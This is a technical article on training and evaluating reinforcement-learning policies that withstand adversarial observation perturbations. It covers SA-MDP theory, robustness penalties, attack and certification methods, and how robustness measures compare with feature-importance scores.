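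## Training a policy to withstand perturbed observations

To train a policy against perturbed observations, researchers must specify exactly what the adversary may do. Most use the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. The SA-MDP adds an adversary that sees the true state $s$ and shows the policy some $s'$ from the allowed set $B(s)$. The policy chooses its action based on $s'$, but the next state and the reward still depend on $s$ and that action.

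The lowest expected return that any adversary can force on a fixed policy, written $\tilde V^\pi(s)$, satisfies

$$\tilde V^\pi(s) = \min_{s' \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|s') \sum_{s_+} p(s_+|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s_+) + \gamma \tilde V^\pi(s_+)\big],$$

where $s_+$ is the next state, $p$ its probability and $R$ the reward. The perturbed $s'$ appears only inside the policy, so the adversary can do harm only by changing the action. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the strongest adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary's "action" is the observation it shows, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Standard algorithms can therefore train an attacker, and several of the strongest attacks work this way.

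Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder, and there may not be one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. The agent earns 1 per step by taking action 2 in the first state or action 1 in the other two, and the adversary may show any state as any other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best ordinary policy earns 100 from every state without an attack. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary always shows a state that makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that flips a coin earns 50 from every state, and no adversary can affect it. A policy that always takes action 1 earns 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first, where it stays forever. Only this policy earns 100 from both of those states under attack, but the coin flip earns more from the first, so no policy is best from all three.

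That proof covers policies that react only to the current observation. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent with memory may do better by noticing patterns in what the adversary shows it, and presents the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria in this setting. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, found that policies with memory can be more robust in practice. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), a later framework called ISA-MDP guarantees an optimal robust policy that agrees with the ordinary optimal policy. The three-state example has no such policy, so the guarantee must depend on further restrictions on the task or the adversary.

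### From changed actions to lost return

Robustness training can still make a policy less vulnerable without finding the best one. Its main justification is a theorem by Zhang and colleagues that limits how much return the strongest adversary can take away:

$$\max_s \big\{V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)\big\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{s' \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|s')\big).$$

The right-hand side is the policy's worst-case sensitivity, measured by total variation, times a constant. The original paper gives the constant as $\alpha = 2\big[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]\max|R|$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the proof had dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one term, and corrected the constant to

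$$\alpha = \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises $\alpha$ from 19,802 to 20,000, so it hardly matters in practice. The constant is so large because one changed action can alter the rest of the episode. The return lies between −100 and 100, so a single change can lower it by up to 200, and the adversary has the equivalent of 100 steps in which to cause such a change.

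The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. No adversary can cause a loss of more than 200 in this example, so the bound is informative only if the total variation stays below 0.01 in every state. The theorem is more useful as a guide for training. Because $\alpha$ does not depend on the policy, reducing the worst-case sensitivity lowers the bound on the loss, and a training algorithm can measure that sensitivity without simulating an attack on a whole episode.

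The converse doesn't hold, because a policy that switches between two equally good actions is sensitive but loses no reward. A penalty on sensitivity still applies to it. The penalty is also zero for a policy that ignores its observations, like the coin flipper. Training therefore has to balance the penalty against the ordinary objective.

### The training loop

In its standard form, robustness training with a penalty repeats five steps:

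1. Run the current policy on unperturbed observations and store the states, actions and rewards.
2. Compute the algorithm's ordinary loss on this batch.
3. For each stored state, search $B(s)$ for the observation that changes the policy's output most, or compute an upper bound on that change.
4. Add up these changes, multiply the sum by a weight $\kappa$, and add the result to the loss.
5. Update the network's weights to reduce the total, then return to step 1.

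The agent never acts on a perturbed observation, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment. The theorem takes the maximum over all states, but the training loop sums over the states the agent visited, the only ones it can observe. Andam and colleagues proved a version of the bound that matches the loop by averaging over visited states instead of taking the maximum.

The penalty depends on the algorithm. For PPO, which improves a stochastic policy in small steps, Zhang and colleagues penalise the largest KL divergence between the policy's action distributions for the true and perturbed observations. DDPG outputs a single continuous action, so the total variation distance between any two different actions is 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the action as if it had a little Gaussian noise, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the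 gap between the actions, and penalise the largest gap.

For a DQN, the only thing that matters is whether the top action changes. If $a^*$ is the preferred action on the true observation, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{s' \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(s',a) - Q(s',a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}.$$

The penalty falls as the lead of $a^*$ grows, until $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ everywhere in $B(s)$. It therefore discourages near-ties between the top two actions.

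### Searching for the worst observation

Step 3 is the expensive one. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, which works well if the network is nearly linear within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its direction as it goes:

$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{B(s)}\big(s^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(s^k))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise and $\eta$ is the step size. The projection moves the observation back to the nearest allowed point. If the budget limits each input separately, the projection clips each reading to within $\epsilon$ of its true value.

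Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the decision. It minimises $\|\delta\|^2 + c\,g(s+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change to the input $s$ and $g$ is positive as long as the network's original choice still scores highest. The attacker tries several values of $c$ to find the smallest successful $\delta$. This search makes the attack slow for a training loop, but it is a good way to measure how close a policy is to choosing a different action.

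When the penalty is the distance between $\pi(\cdot|s)$ and $\pi(\cdot|s')$, a gradient search for the $s'$ that maximizes it never moves if it starts at $s' = s$, because the distance is smallest there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the original code implemented SGLD incorrectly and that later projects that built on it repeated the mistake.

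The maximal action difference (MAD) attack maximises the same KL divergence that the training penalises, but this may change the action greatly without doing any harm. A critic attack instead tries to reduce the return by looking for the perturbed state $s'$ that minimises $Q(s, \pi(s'))$. $Q$ must be evaluated at the true state $s$, because the attacker wants an action that is bad in that state. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack was less successful because it evaluated $Q$ at the perturbed state.

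The strength of a critic attack depends on the accuracy of its Q-values, so the robust Sarsa (RS) attack learns a new Q-function from the trained policy's trajectories. It also penalises large changes in $Q$ when the action changes slightly, because an estimate that isn't smooth gives unreliable gradients for the attack to follow.

Two further attacks train an adversary by reinforcement learning, so it can accept less damage now to cause more later. In SA-RL, the adversary outputs the perturbation directly. This is a lot to learn when there are hundreds of sensor readings, so in PA-AD the adversary chooses only a target action for the victim, and a gradient step finds a perturbation that produces that action.

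### Bounding the worst observation

Any search can miss the worst case, so its result is a lower limit on the true sensitivity. Output bounds give an upper limit, because they enclose every output the network could produce for any observation in $B(s)$, and usually others as well.

Interval bound propagation passes a range instead of a number through each layer. Suppose an input of 0.5 may vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, two hidden units each copy it, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0. But interval propagation keeps only each unit's range, 0.4 to 0.6, so it gives an output range of −0.2 to 0.2.

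Convex relaxation avoids this error by bounding each unit's output with linear functions of the input. In the example, both units are the same linear function, so they cancel exactly. But relaxation loses accuracy where a unit's function bends. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so it bends at 0. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper bound is a line from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1, which allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. These errors build up over many layers.

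Training that minimises an upper bound on the worst case also limits the worst case itself, and it rewards networks for which the bound is tight. In Zhang and colleagues' Atari tests, with a budget of one grey level per pixel, a DQN trained with PGD and one trained with convex relaxation both kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack. The bounds certified all of the convex-relaxation DQN's actions but none of the PGD-trained DQN's.

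A much cruder bound multiplies the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, observe that setting weights to zero can never increase this product. They conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust, but their theorem proves only that the bound never gets worse. The subtraction example is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Pruning the connection from the second unit lowers the product, but the output, which had been constant, now varies with the input. Moderate pruning was still useful in their experiments, where it raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the clean return (the return without an attack).

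### The methods developed before 2025

The earliest defences trained the agent on attacked observations, which can prevent it from learning the task. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO earned a return of 3,168 after ordinary training but only 174 after training with attacks on half of the steps, even when nobody attacked the finished policy. With the KL penalty and an SGLD search, PPO earned 3,523 without an attack. Under the strongest attack it earned 1,403, compared with 733 for the ordinary policy. On a humanoid robot, the penalty raised the return under attack from 884 to 6,074.

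RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the ordinary loss instead of adding a penalty on all changes in the policy's output. It uses output bounds to estimate the worst loss an attack could cause. In this calculation, each action that did better than average gets the lowest probability that any perturbation could give it, and each action that did worse gets the highest. A change between equally good actions therefore adds little to the loss.

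Zhang and Chen's method, ATLA, alternates between training an adversary against the current policy and training the policy on observations perturbed by the adversary. It is called SA-ATLA when used with the SA-RL adversary and PA-ATLA when used with PA-AD. Both versions account for the long-term effects of an attack, but they need a second agent and more interaction with the environment.

WocaR-RL, from 2022, estimates long-term damage without collecting attacked episodes. It trains an extra network $\underline Q$ towards the target

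$$y = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}_{adv}(s_+)} \underline Q(s_+, \hat a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{adv}(s_+)$ contains the actions that some allowed perturbation could bring about in the next state. The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. The published method also includes a KL penalty with more weight on states where a wrong action would be costly, although Andam and colleagues found that the released code leaves this weighting out.

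### Reusing ordinary episodes and learning the weight

Two methods from September 2026 try to remove the main inconveniences of these families. The first, adversarial importance sampling (Advis), estimates the return under attack from episodes that the agent played without one. It gives each episode a weight,

$$\rho = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{old}(a_k|s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that played the episode and $\pi^{wc}$ is RADIAL's worst-case probability. The average of weight times return is the estimated return under attack. Episodes whose actions would be unlikely under attack count for little. Training then maximises this estimate or reduces its gap from the ordinary return, and which version works best depends on the task.

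Products of many ratios are unstable. If an attack halves the probability of every action, the weight after ten steps is about 0.001. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of play, increase the budget gradually during training, and normalise the weights. Another problem is that RADIAL picks the worst probability for each action separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1, and there may be no single perturbation that produces them all. The estimates can be unbiased or consistent, as the paper describes them, only if $\pi^{wc}$ is a real policy, so they are safer to use as a training signal than as a forecast of the return.

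The second method addresses the choice of penalty weight, which researchers normally set by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead fix a tolerance $\Delta$, the largest acceptable gap between the clean and the attacked return, and let the algorithm adjust the weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\big).$$

Here $C$ is an upper bound on the gap and $\nu$ is a step size. The weight rises while the bound exceeds the tolerance and falls afterwards. Training with a fixed weight is the special case $\nu = 0$. The RaC ("robustness as a constraint") family includes RaC-SA, which uses the KL penalty, RaC-Radial, which adds the RADIAL loss, and RaC-Mono, which requires the worst-case return to improve at every update.

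The tolerance doesn't guarantee a limit on how much return an attack can remove. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of up to 1 and a return of 100, a tolerance of 20% would require an average total variation of at most 0.001. The implementation also drops some terms of the bound. In Hopper, RaC-SA did best with a tolerance of 20%, yet the strongest attack cut its return by 53%. A stricter tolerance did not always help. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, RaC-Radial's return under attack was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, compared with 4,680 at 20%.

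The same paper tries to explain why adding the KL penalty to other methods helps. The explanation is convincing for RADIAL, whose loss estimates the damage as if the agent kept visiting the same states. The penalty accounts for the attack leading the agent to different ones. The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL doesn't explain why the penalty helps, because it is just the KL bound rearranged: its first term equals the negative of the gap, by a standard identity that the paper quotes.

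The table combines the results of both September papers, which share their baseline agents and should count as one experiment. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any of three families of attack. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot. The perturbation budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training hours |
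| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 2.2 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.4 |
| RADIAL + KL penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 2.5 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.5 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4.6 |
| WocaR-RL without penalty | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.5 |
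| WocaR-RL + KL penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 2.8 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.7 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 2.5 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 3.0 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 | 3.2 |

The Advis paper reports that its method has the best worst-case returns in all three tasks, but it compares the methods without the KL penalty that earlier work had added to several of them. When the versions with the penalty are included, Advis leads only in Hopper. It is still the fastest robust method to train, taking 1.7 hours with batches similar to those of the other robust methods, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary PPO.

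No method is best in every case. Combining the KL penalty with a loss that accounts for consequences seems the safest choice, and the gain in Walker2d, from 185 to 4,444 for WocaR-RL, is far too large to be noise. Differences of a few hundred points mean much less, because standard deviations in Walker2d often exceed 1,000. For each method, the researchers also reported the agent that did best against the attacks in the table, which inflates every score.

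### How to tell whether a policy is robust

An attack can only give an upper bound on a policy's robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d policy, trained without a defence, earned a return of 4,620 when it was not attacked. The RS attack reduced this to 914, while random noise, the critic attack and the MAD attack each left it at 4,469 or more. Testing with only those three would have made the policy look robust.

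Learned attacks have a subtler form of the same problem, because they need tuning. Andam and colleagues trained 432 PA-AD attackers with different settings against each of six defences and found that the strongest 5% for each defence had little in common. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore be weak against another, and a new method can look robust simply because nobody tuned the attack for it. For the table above, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200.

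Results for the KL penalty in Walker2d show how much the choice of evaluation can affect measured robustness. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 2,468 under their strongest attack. In the 2026 evaluation, the return was 401 with the same penalty and attack budget. The two evaluations used different attacks, but their agents, code and simulator versions also differed, so the attacks may not account for the whole drop.

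A policy's average score over all attackers hides the failures that matter most. Alternatives are its minimum score and its conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. In Walker2d, Advis does better than the KL penalty when the average covers the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and the KL penalty does better when it covers more. The better policy therefore depends on whether the designer is more concerned about a determined attacker or a typical one.

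The full set of attacks takes about 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one task. Running fewer attacks with randomly chosen settings can be nearly as effective. Against PA-ATLA agents, the strongest of 56 randomly chosen RS attackers came close to the strongest from the full grid of 432 but never beat it.

### Certified actions and certified returns

A certificate is a lower bound on robustness that holds against any attack. The simplest kind covers single actions. If the output bounds show that the preferred action ranks first throughout $B(s)$, no adversary can change it. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their DQN, so the game would unfold exactly as it did without an adversary, and the return is certified too. In RoadRunner, they could certify only 47.5% of the actions. One changed action may lead to unchecked states, so this percentage doesn't guarantee any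 particular return, even though the score held up under a 50-step PGD attack.

CARRL (2020) uses the bounds at run time to pick the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value. Other methods certify the return by smoothing, or adding Gaussian noise to every observation before passing it to the policy. A small perturbation then barely changes the distribution of noisy observations, so the average return can't change much. The certificate applies to the noisy policy, which may perform worse than the original.

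Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend smoothing to designers who dislike risk. They replace the expected return with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which subtracts a charge for variable returns. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, the total variation between the clouds before and after the shift is at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The certificate is the lowest value consistent with a change of that size. Because the calculation uses sampled episodes, it holds with 99% confidence.

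Policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher certificates than risk-neutral ones. In the Lunar Lander game, certificates improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Li and colleagues say that risk aversion helps in a machine-repair task because cautious policies repair early, so an error in the observed condition of the machine doesn't change their decision.

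That may be part of it, but the largest gains came at large budgets, where the certificates contain little information. In Lunar Lander, with noise of 0.05, the total variation is 0.38 for a perturbation of 0.05 and 0.95 for one of 0.2. The tests used perturbations of up to 1. When the total variation is near 1, the certificate is close to the lowest return in ordinary play, which risk-averse training tends to raise anyway.

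These certificates also use a different budget from robustness training. Li and colleagues limit the total perturbation over an episode and assume that the adversary uses it all on the first observation. Tests of robust training give the adversary a new budget at every step. If the total is the square root of the sum of the squared per-step perturbations, a total of 0.3 spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows less than 0.01 per step.

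### What robustness costs and where it stops

Robust policies often score lower when nobody attacks them. In Freeway, the certified DQN scored 30 and the ordinary one 34. In Hopper, the two most robust methods in the table have clean returns of about 2,600, compared with 3,555 for the KL penalty alone. But the penalty raised the humanoid's clean return from 5,271 to 6,624, and Zhang and colleagues saw similar gains in other tasks with many sensor readings, perhaps because a smoother policy is easier to learn there. Still, if attacks are unlikely, a designer may reasonably prefer to train with a smaller perturbation budget or none.

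Robustness within the budget is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside it. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested Atari policies on natural changes to the whole image, such as altered brightness, blur and rotation. Policies with ordinary training were more robust to these changes than those with adversarial training. A 10% change in brightness moves a white pixel by about 25 grey levels, while the usual Atari budget is a single level, so the training does not constrain what the policy does on such a frame. That explains why robustness training might not help, but not why it would do harm. Neither a high return under attack nor a certificate covers dirty lenses or changing light, so designers who expect them should test for them directly.

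## Why the two uses can rank the same features differently

Robustness training often acts mainly on features other than those an importance map marks as important, even though importance maps and robustness penalties measure the same distance. For example, losing a sensor completely may change a robot's decision even though small errors in the sensor's readings hardly matter, and the reverse can also be true. Importance scores also often differ from one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

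### One distance, two ways to choose the change

A removal score is the distance $D\big(f(s),\, f(s'_i)\big)$ for one change that the analyst has chosen. The robustness penalty, in the notation of Andam and colleagues, averages a maximum over visited states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[\max_{s' \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|s')\big)\Big],$$

where $d^\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each state. If $B(s)$ were wide enough to contain $s'_i$, the maximum could never be smaller than the removal score (for the same output and distance). Realistic budgets are far too small for that, so neither number bounds the other.

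The penalty is a single number for the whole observation, so comparing it with importance scores means dividing it among the features. For a linear score this division is exact. Let $f(s) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let the adversary move each $x_i$ by some $\delta_i$ of at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. The score changes by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$, so

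$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \big|f(s+\delta) - f(s)\big| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

and feature $i$ contributes a share of $\epsilon|w_i|$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses this argument to show that the fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible perturbation of a logistic regression.

Replacing $x_i$ with its mean $\mu_i$ changes the same score by $|w_i|\,|x_i - \mu_i|$. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is also the size of the feature's marginal Shapley value. Both measurements therefore multiply the size of the weight, the removal score by the feature's distance from its mean and the worst case by a budget that is the same for every feature. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) similarly distinguishes attributions that give the function's sensitivity from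 those that give the change in its value, and recommends comparing the two kinds separately.

### Two sensors that measure the same thing

Suppose a robot has two sensors for the same quantity, and the second reports it in a unit 50 times as large, so $x_2 = x_1/50$ in every visited state. Both readings average 0, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1 respectively. The robot drives on if the logit $x_1 + 10x_2$ is positive and otherwise stops. At the observation (5, 0.1), the logit is 6.

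Setting the first sensor's reading to its mean lowers the logit by 5, and setting the second sensor's reading to its mean lowers it by 1. An adversary that can change each reading by up to $\epsilon = 0.05$ can change the logit by 0.05 through the first sensor and by 0.5 through the second. The order reverses because $\epsilon$ is measured in the sensors' raw units, and 0.05 is 1% of a standard deviation for the first sensor but half a standard deviation for the second.

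The shares also depend on how the budget is measured. If the adversary must keep the square root of the sum of squared changes below $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the shares are 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives the general rule that each way of measuring the perturbation has a matching way of measuring the weights.

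A second policy with the logit $1.2x_1$ acts identically in every visited state, because $10x_2$ always equals $0.2x_1$ in those states. The table compares the two policies at (5, 0.1).

| Score | $x_1 + 10x_2$: first sensor | $x_1 + 10x_2$: second sensor | $1.2x_1$: first sensor | $1.2x_1$: second sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal (set to mean) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Worst-case share, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 |
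| Conditional Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The conditional Shapley values, which fill in a hidden reading from matching visited states, are 3 for each sensor under both policies. Either reading alone determines the logit of 6, so whichever sensor comes first in the random order gets all the credit.

A robustness penalty favours the second policy, whose total worst-case change is 0.06 compared with 0.55 for the first. No other linear policy with the same behaviour has a smaller worst-case change. To match that behaviour, the weights must satisfy $w_1 + w_2/50 = 1.2$, so one unit of $w_1$ has the same effect as 50 units of $w_2$ but adds only one unit to the sum of absolute weights. The 2023 analysis of linear regression similarly proves that when many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly and the budget is small enough, adversarial training selects the set with the smallest norm.

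The penalty can differ between these policies only because the adversary may show contradictory readings, such as 4.95 from the first sensor and 0.05 from the second, which corresponds to 2.5 on the first. If the adversary had to keep the readings consistent, it could move the first by 0.05 and the second by only 0.001, and the logit would change by 0.06 under either policy. Robustness training therefore involves a choice similar to the one between marginal and conditional replacement, but it is usually made without discussion, by using a budget that limits each input separately.

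### What each number is good for

The removal score measures the effect of a sensor failing and reporting its average from then on. For the first policy, the first sensor is the one that needs a backup. The worst-case share measures how much effect a small error can have. For the same policy, the second sensor needs more careful calibration, at least if both sensors have errors of about 0.05. The conditional Shapley value measures what information the decision reflects, regardless of which sensor the network uses.

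Chen, Janizek and colleagues ran two experiments that separate some of these purposes. In the first, simulated loan applicants changed their highest-ranked features, one at a time, to the average value. Following the marginal ranking lowered their predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test makes the same replacement that defines the marginal score. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. It was better for learning about the data because the model used only some of the genes in each correlated group.

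When an analyst averages the scores over an episode, the averages also come mostly from different states. At (0, 0), both sensors read their mean, so both removal scores are zero. The logit is zero too, so the slightest error determines whether the robot drives on. The adversary can change the first policy's action probabilities by 0.134 in total variation at (0, 0), but by only 0.0018 at (5, 0.1), where one action already has a probability near 1. A penalty on changes in the probabilities therefore comes mostly from states where the decision is close, which in this example have readings near the mean. The removal scores on the logit come mostly from states with extreme readings. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes a related effect in adversarial training of a logistic regression, where the penalty on the weights can fade once the model's predictions are confident enough.

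### Measuring the budget in standard deviations

One fix is to give each feature a budget proportional to how much it normally varies. If $\epsilon$ is 1% of each feature's standard deviation, the adversary can move the first reading by 0.05 and the second by 0.001. The shares become 0.05 and 0.01, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the removal scores. This also changes robustness training, because both policies now have a total of 0.06 and the penalty no longer favours either.

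In simulated robot tasks, it is roughly standard practice to scale the perturbation budget to how much each reading varies. Zhang and colleagues do this by applying the budget to normalised observations. Atari budgets instead allow every pixel to change by the same number of grey levels. For example, the adversary may change any pixel by one level, even though a pixel that the ball crosses may vary by 200 levels during play and a background pixel may not vary at all.

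Rescaling restores the order exactly, but only because the two readings are always the same number of standard deviations from their means. When features vary independently, one may be near its mean at a given moment. Its removal score is then close to zero even if its weight is large, while its worst-case share stays the same.

### A feature that has saturated

Rescaling cannot make the two rankings agree when the network's response to a feature has levelled off. An example is the logit $3\tanh(4x_3) + x_1$, where both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At $x_3 = 2$ and $x_1 = 1$, the logit is very nearly 4. Setting $x_3$ to its mean lowers the logit by about 3, while setting $x_1$ to its mean lowers it by 1. However, a small change in $x_1$ affects the logit more than the same change in $x_3$, because the tanh term is almost flat at $x_3 = 2$.

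The slope in $x_3$, however, is only about 0.000005. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an adversary can move the logit by 0.05 through $x_1$ but by less than 0.000001 through $x_3$. Changing $x_3$ can move the logit more than changing $x_1$ only when the budget exceeds about 1.9, which is nearly the whole distance from $x_3$ to its mean.

A network can therefore reduce its penalty by saturating, without depending any less on the feature. The penalty is larger near $x_3 = 0$, where a perturbation within the same budget of 0.05 can shift the logit by 0.59, but this adds little to the overall penalty if the agent rarely visits such states.

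Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled photographs from black to full brightness and recorded how the Inception image classifier responded. The outputs changed mostly at low brightness and had flattened by full brightness. The intermediate layers also saturated, so softmax was not the only cause.

In control tasks, too, the ranking can depend on the size of the change. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested a policy trained with PPO on Hopper, a one-legged robot, by adding a constant error to one reading at a time. The policy's return without any error was 3,548. The table gives its average return over 20 episodes for four of the 11 readings.

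| Error added | Height | Vertical speed | Torso's turning speed | Torso angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,435 | 3,476 | 3,581 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,035 | 3,396 | 3,576 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 1,968 | 1,627 | 3,469 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 995 | 415 | 3,584 |

For errors up to 0.3, those in the height reading reduce return the most. At 0.4, the largest drop comes from errors in the torso's turning speed, which had seemed almost harmless at 0.2. The experiment covers one policy and errors in one direction only, and it measures return instead of the change in output. The drops are still much too large to be due to chance, and a test at 0.2 alone would have missed the effect of errors in turning speed.

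Chen, Liu and Katz propose replacing the uniform $\epsilon$ with a separate budget for every feature in every state. The budgets are as wide as possible within a limit on the expected loss of return. A narrow budget marks a feature that the policy is sensitive to in that state, for example when the robot is about to fall, so the budgets also serve as importance scores.

The method still has two problems from the examples above. It maximizes the sum of the budgets, which depends on the units of the readings. It also computes the budgets from the slope and curvature at the true observation. Both are close to zero for a saturated feature like $x_3$, so the formula would permit an error large enough to reach the steep part of the curve. The method caps each budget, but the paper warns that its formula becomes unreliable when many budgets reach the cap.

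### The smallest change that alters the decision

Instead of fixing the size of a change and measuring its effect, an analyst can fix the effect and look for the smallest change that produces it. For a policy with discrete actions, the natural effect is a different action:

$$d_i(s) = \min\{|\delta| : \text{moving feature } i \text{ by } \delta \text{ changes the action}\}.$$

A small distance means an important feature, so the importance score is usually $1/d_i$. The analyst needs neither a replacement value nor a budget.

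For a linear score, the distance is the policy's margin divided by $|w_i|$, which gives the same ranking as the worst-case shares. The first robot policy changes its decision when the first reading falls by 6 or the second by 0.6. In standard deviations, these distances are 1.2 and 6, so changing the unit reverses the ranking here as well.

In the saturated example, the new score has an advantage because its search continues until the logit reaches zero, and so finds the steep part of the curve. The logit of 4 reaches zero when $x_3$ falls by 2.09 or $x_1$ falls by 4, so $x_3$ ranks first, as it does by removal. But if $x_1$ were 4, the logit would be 7, and no change in $x_3$ alone could bring it below 1. The distance for $x_3$ would be infinite and its importance zero, although removing it would still lower the logit by 3.

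Researchers first used such distances on classifiers. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) uses them to judge other explanations. If an explanation picks the right features, small changes to them should be enough to alter the prediction, while changes to all the others should need to be large to have that effect. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) notes that a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs, can find the smallest distance by repeatedly halving the search range.

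### Reinfier and a network that controls internet traffic

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, brought this search to reinforcement learning with a tool called Reinfier. For one feature, it works as follows:

1. Hold the other features fixed and let this one vary by up to some $\epsilon$.
2. Ask a verifier whether the output can then change by more than a set tolerance.
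3. If the verifier proves that it can't, try a larger $\epsilon$. If the verifier finds a counterexample, use its value to shrink the range.
4. Repeat until the range is as narrow as the required precision.

The search ends at the perturbation size where the verifier's result switches from "proven" to "falsified", which Yang and colleagues call a breakpoint. The breakpoint serves as an explanation because its reciprocal is the feature's importance. It also guarantees that no error up to that size in this feature alone can move the output beyond the tolerance.

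The guarantee doesn't cover errors in several features at once. The first robot policy tolerates an error of almost 0.6 in its second sensor or almost 6 in its first, but an adversary who can alter both readings needs an error of only 0.55 in each.

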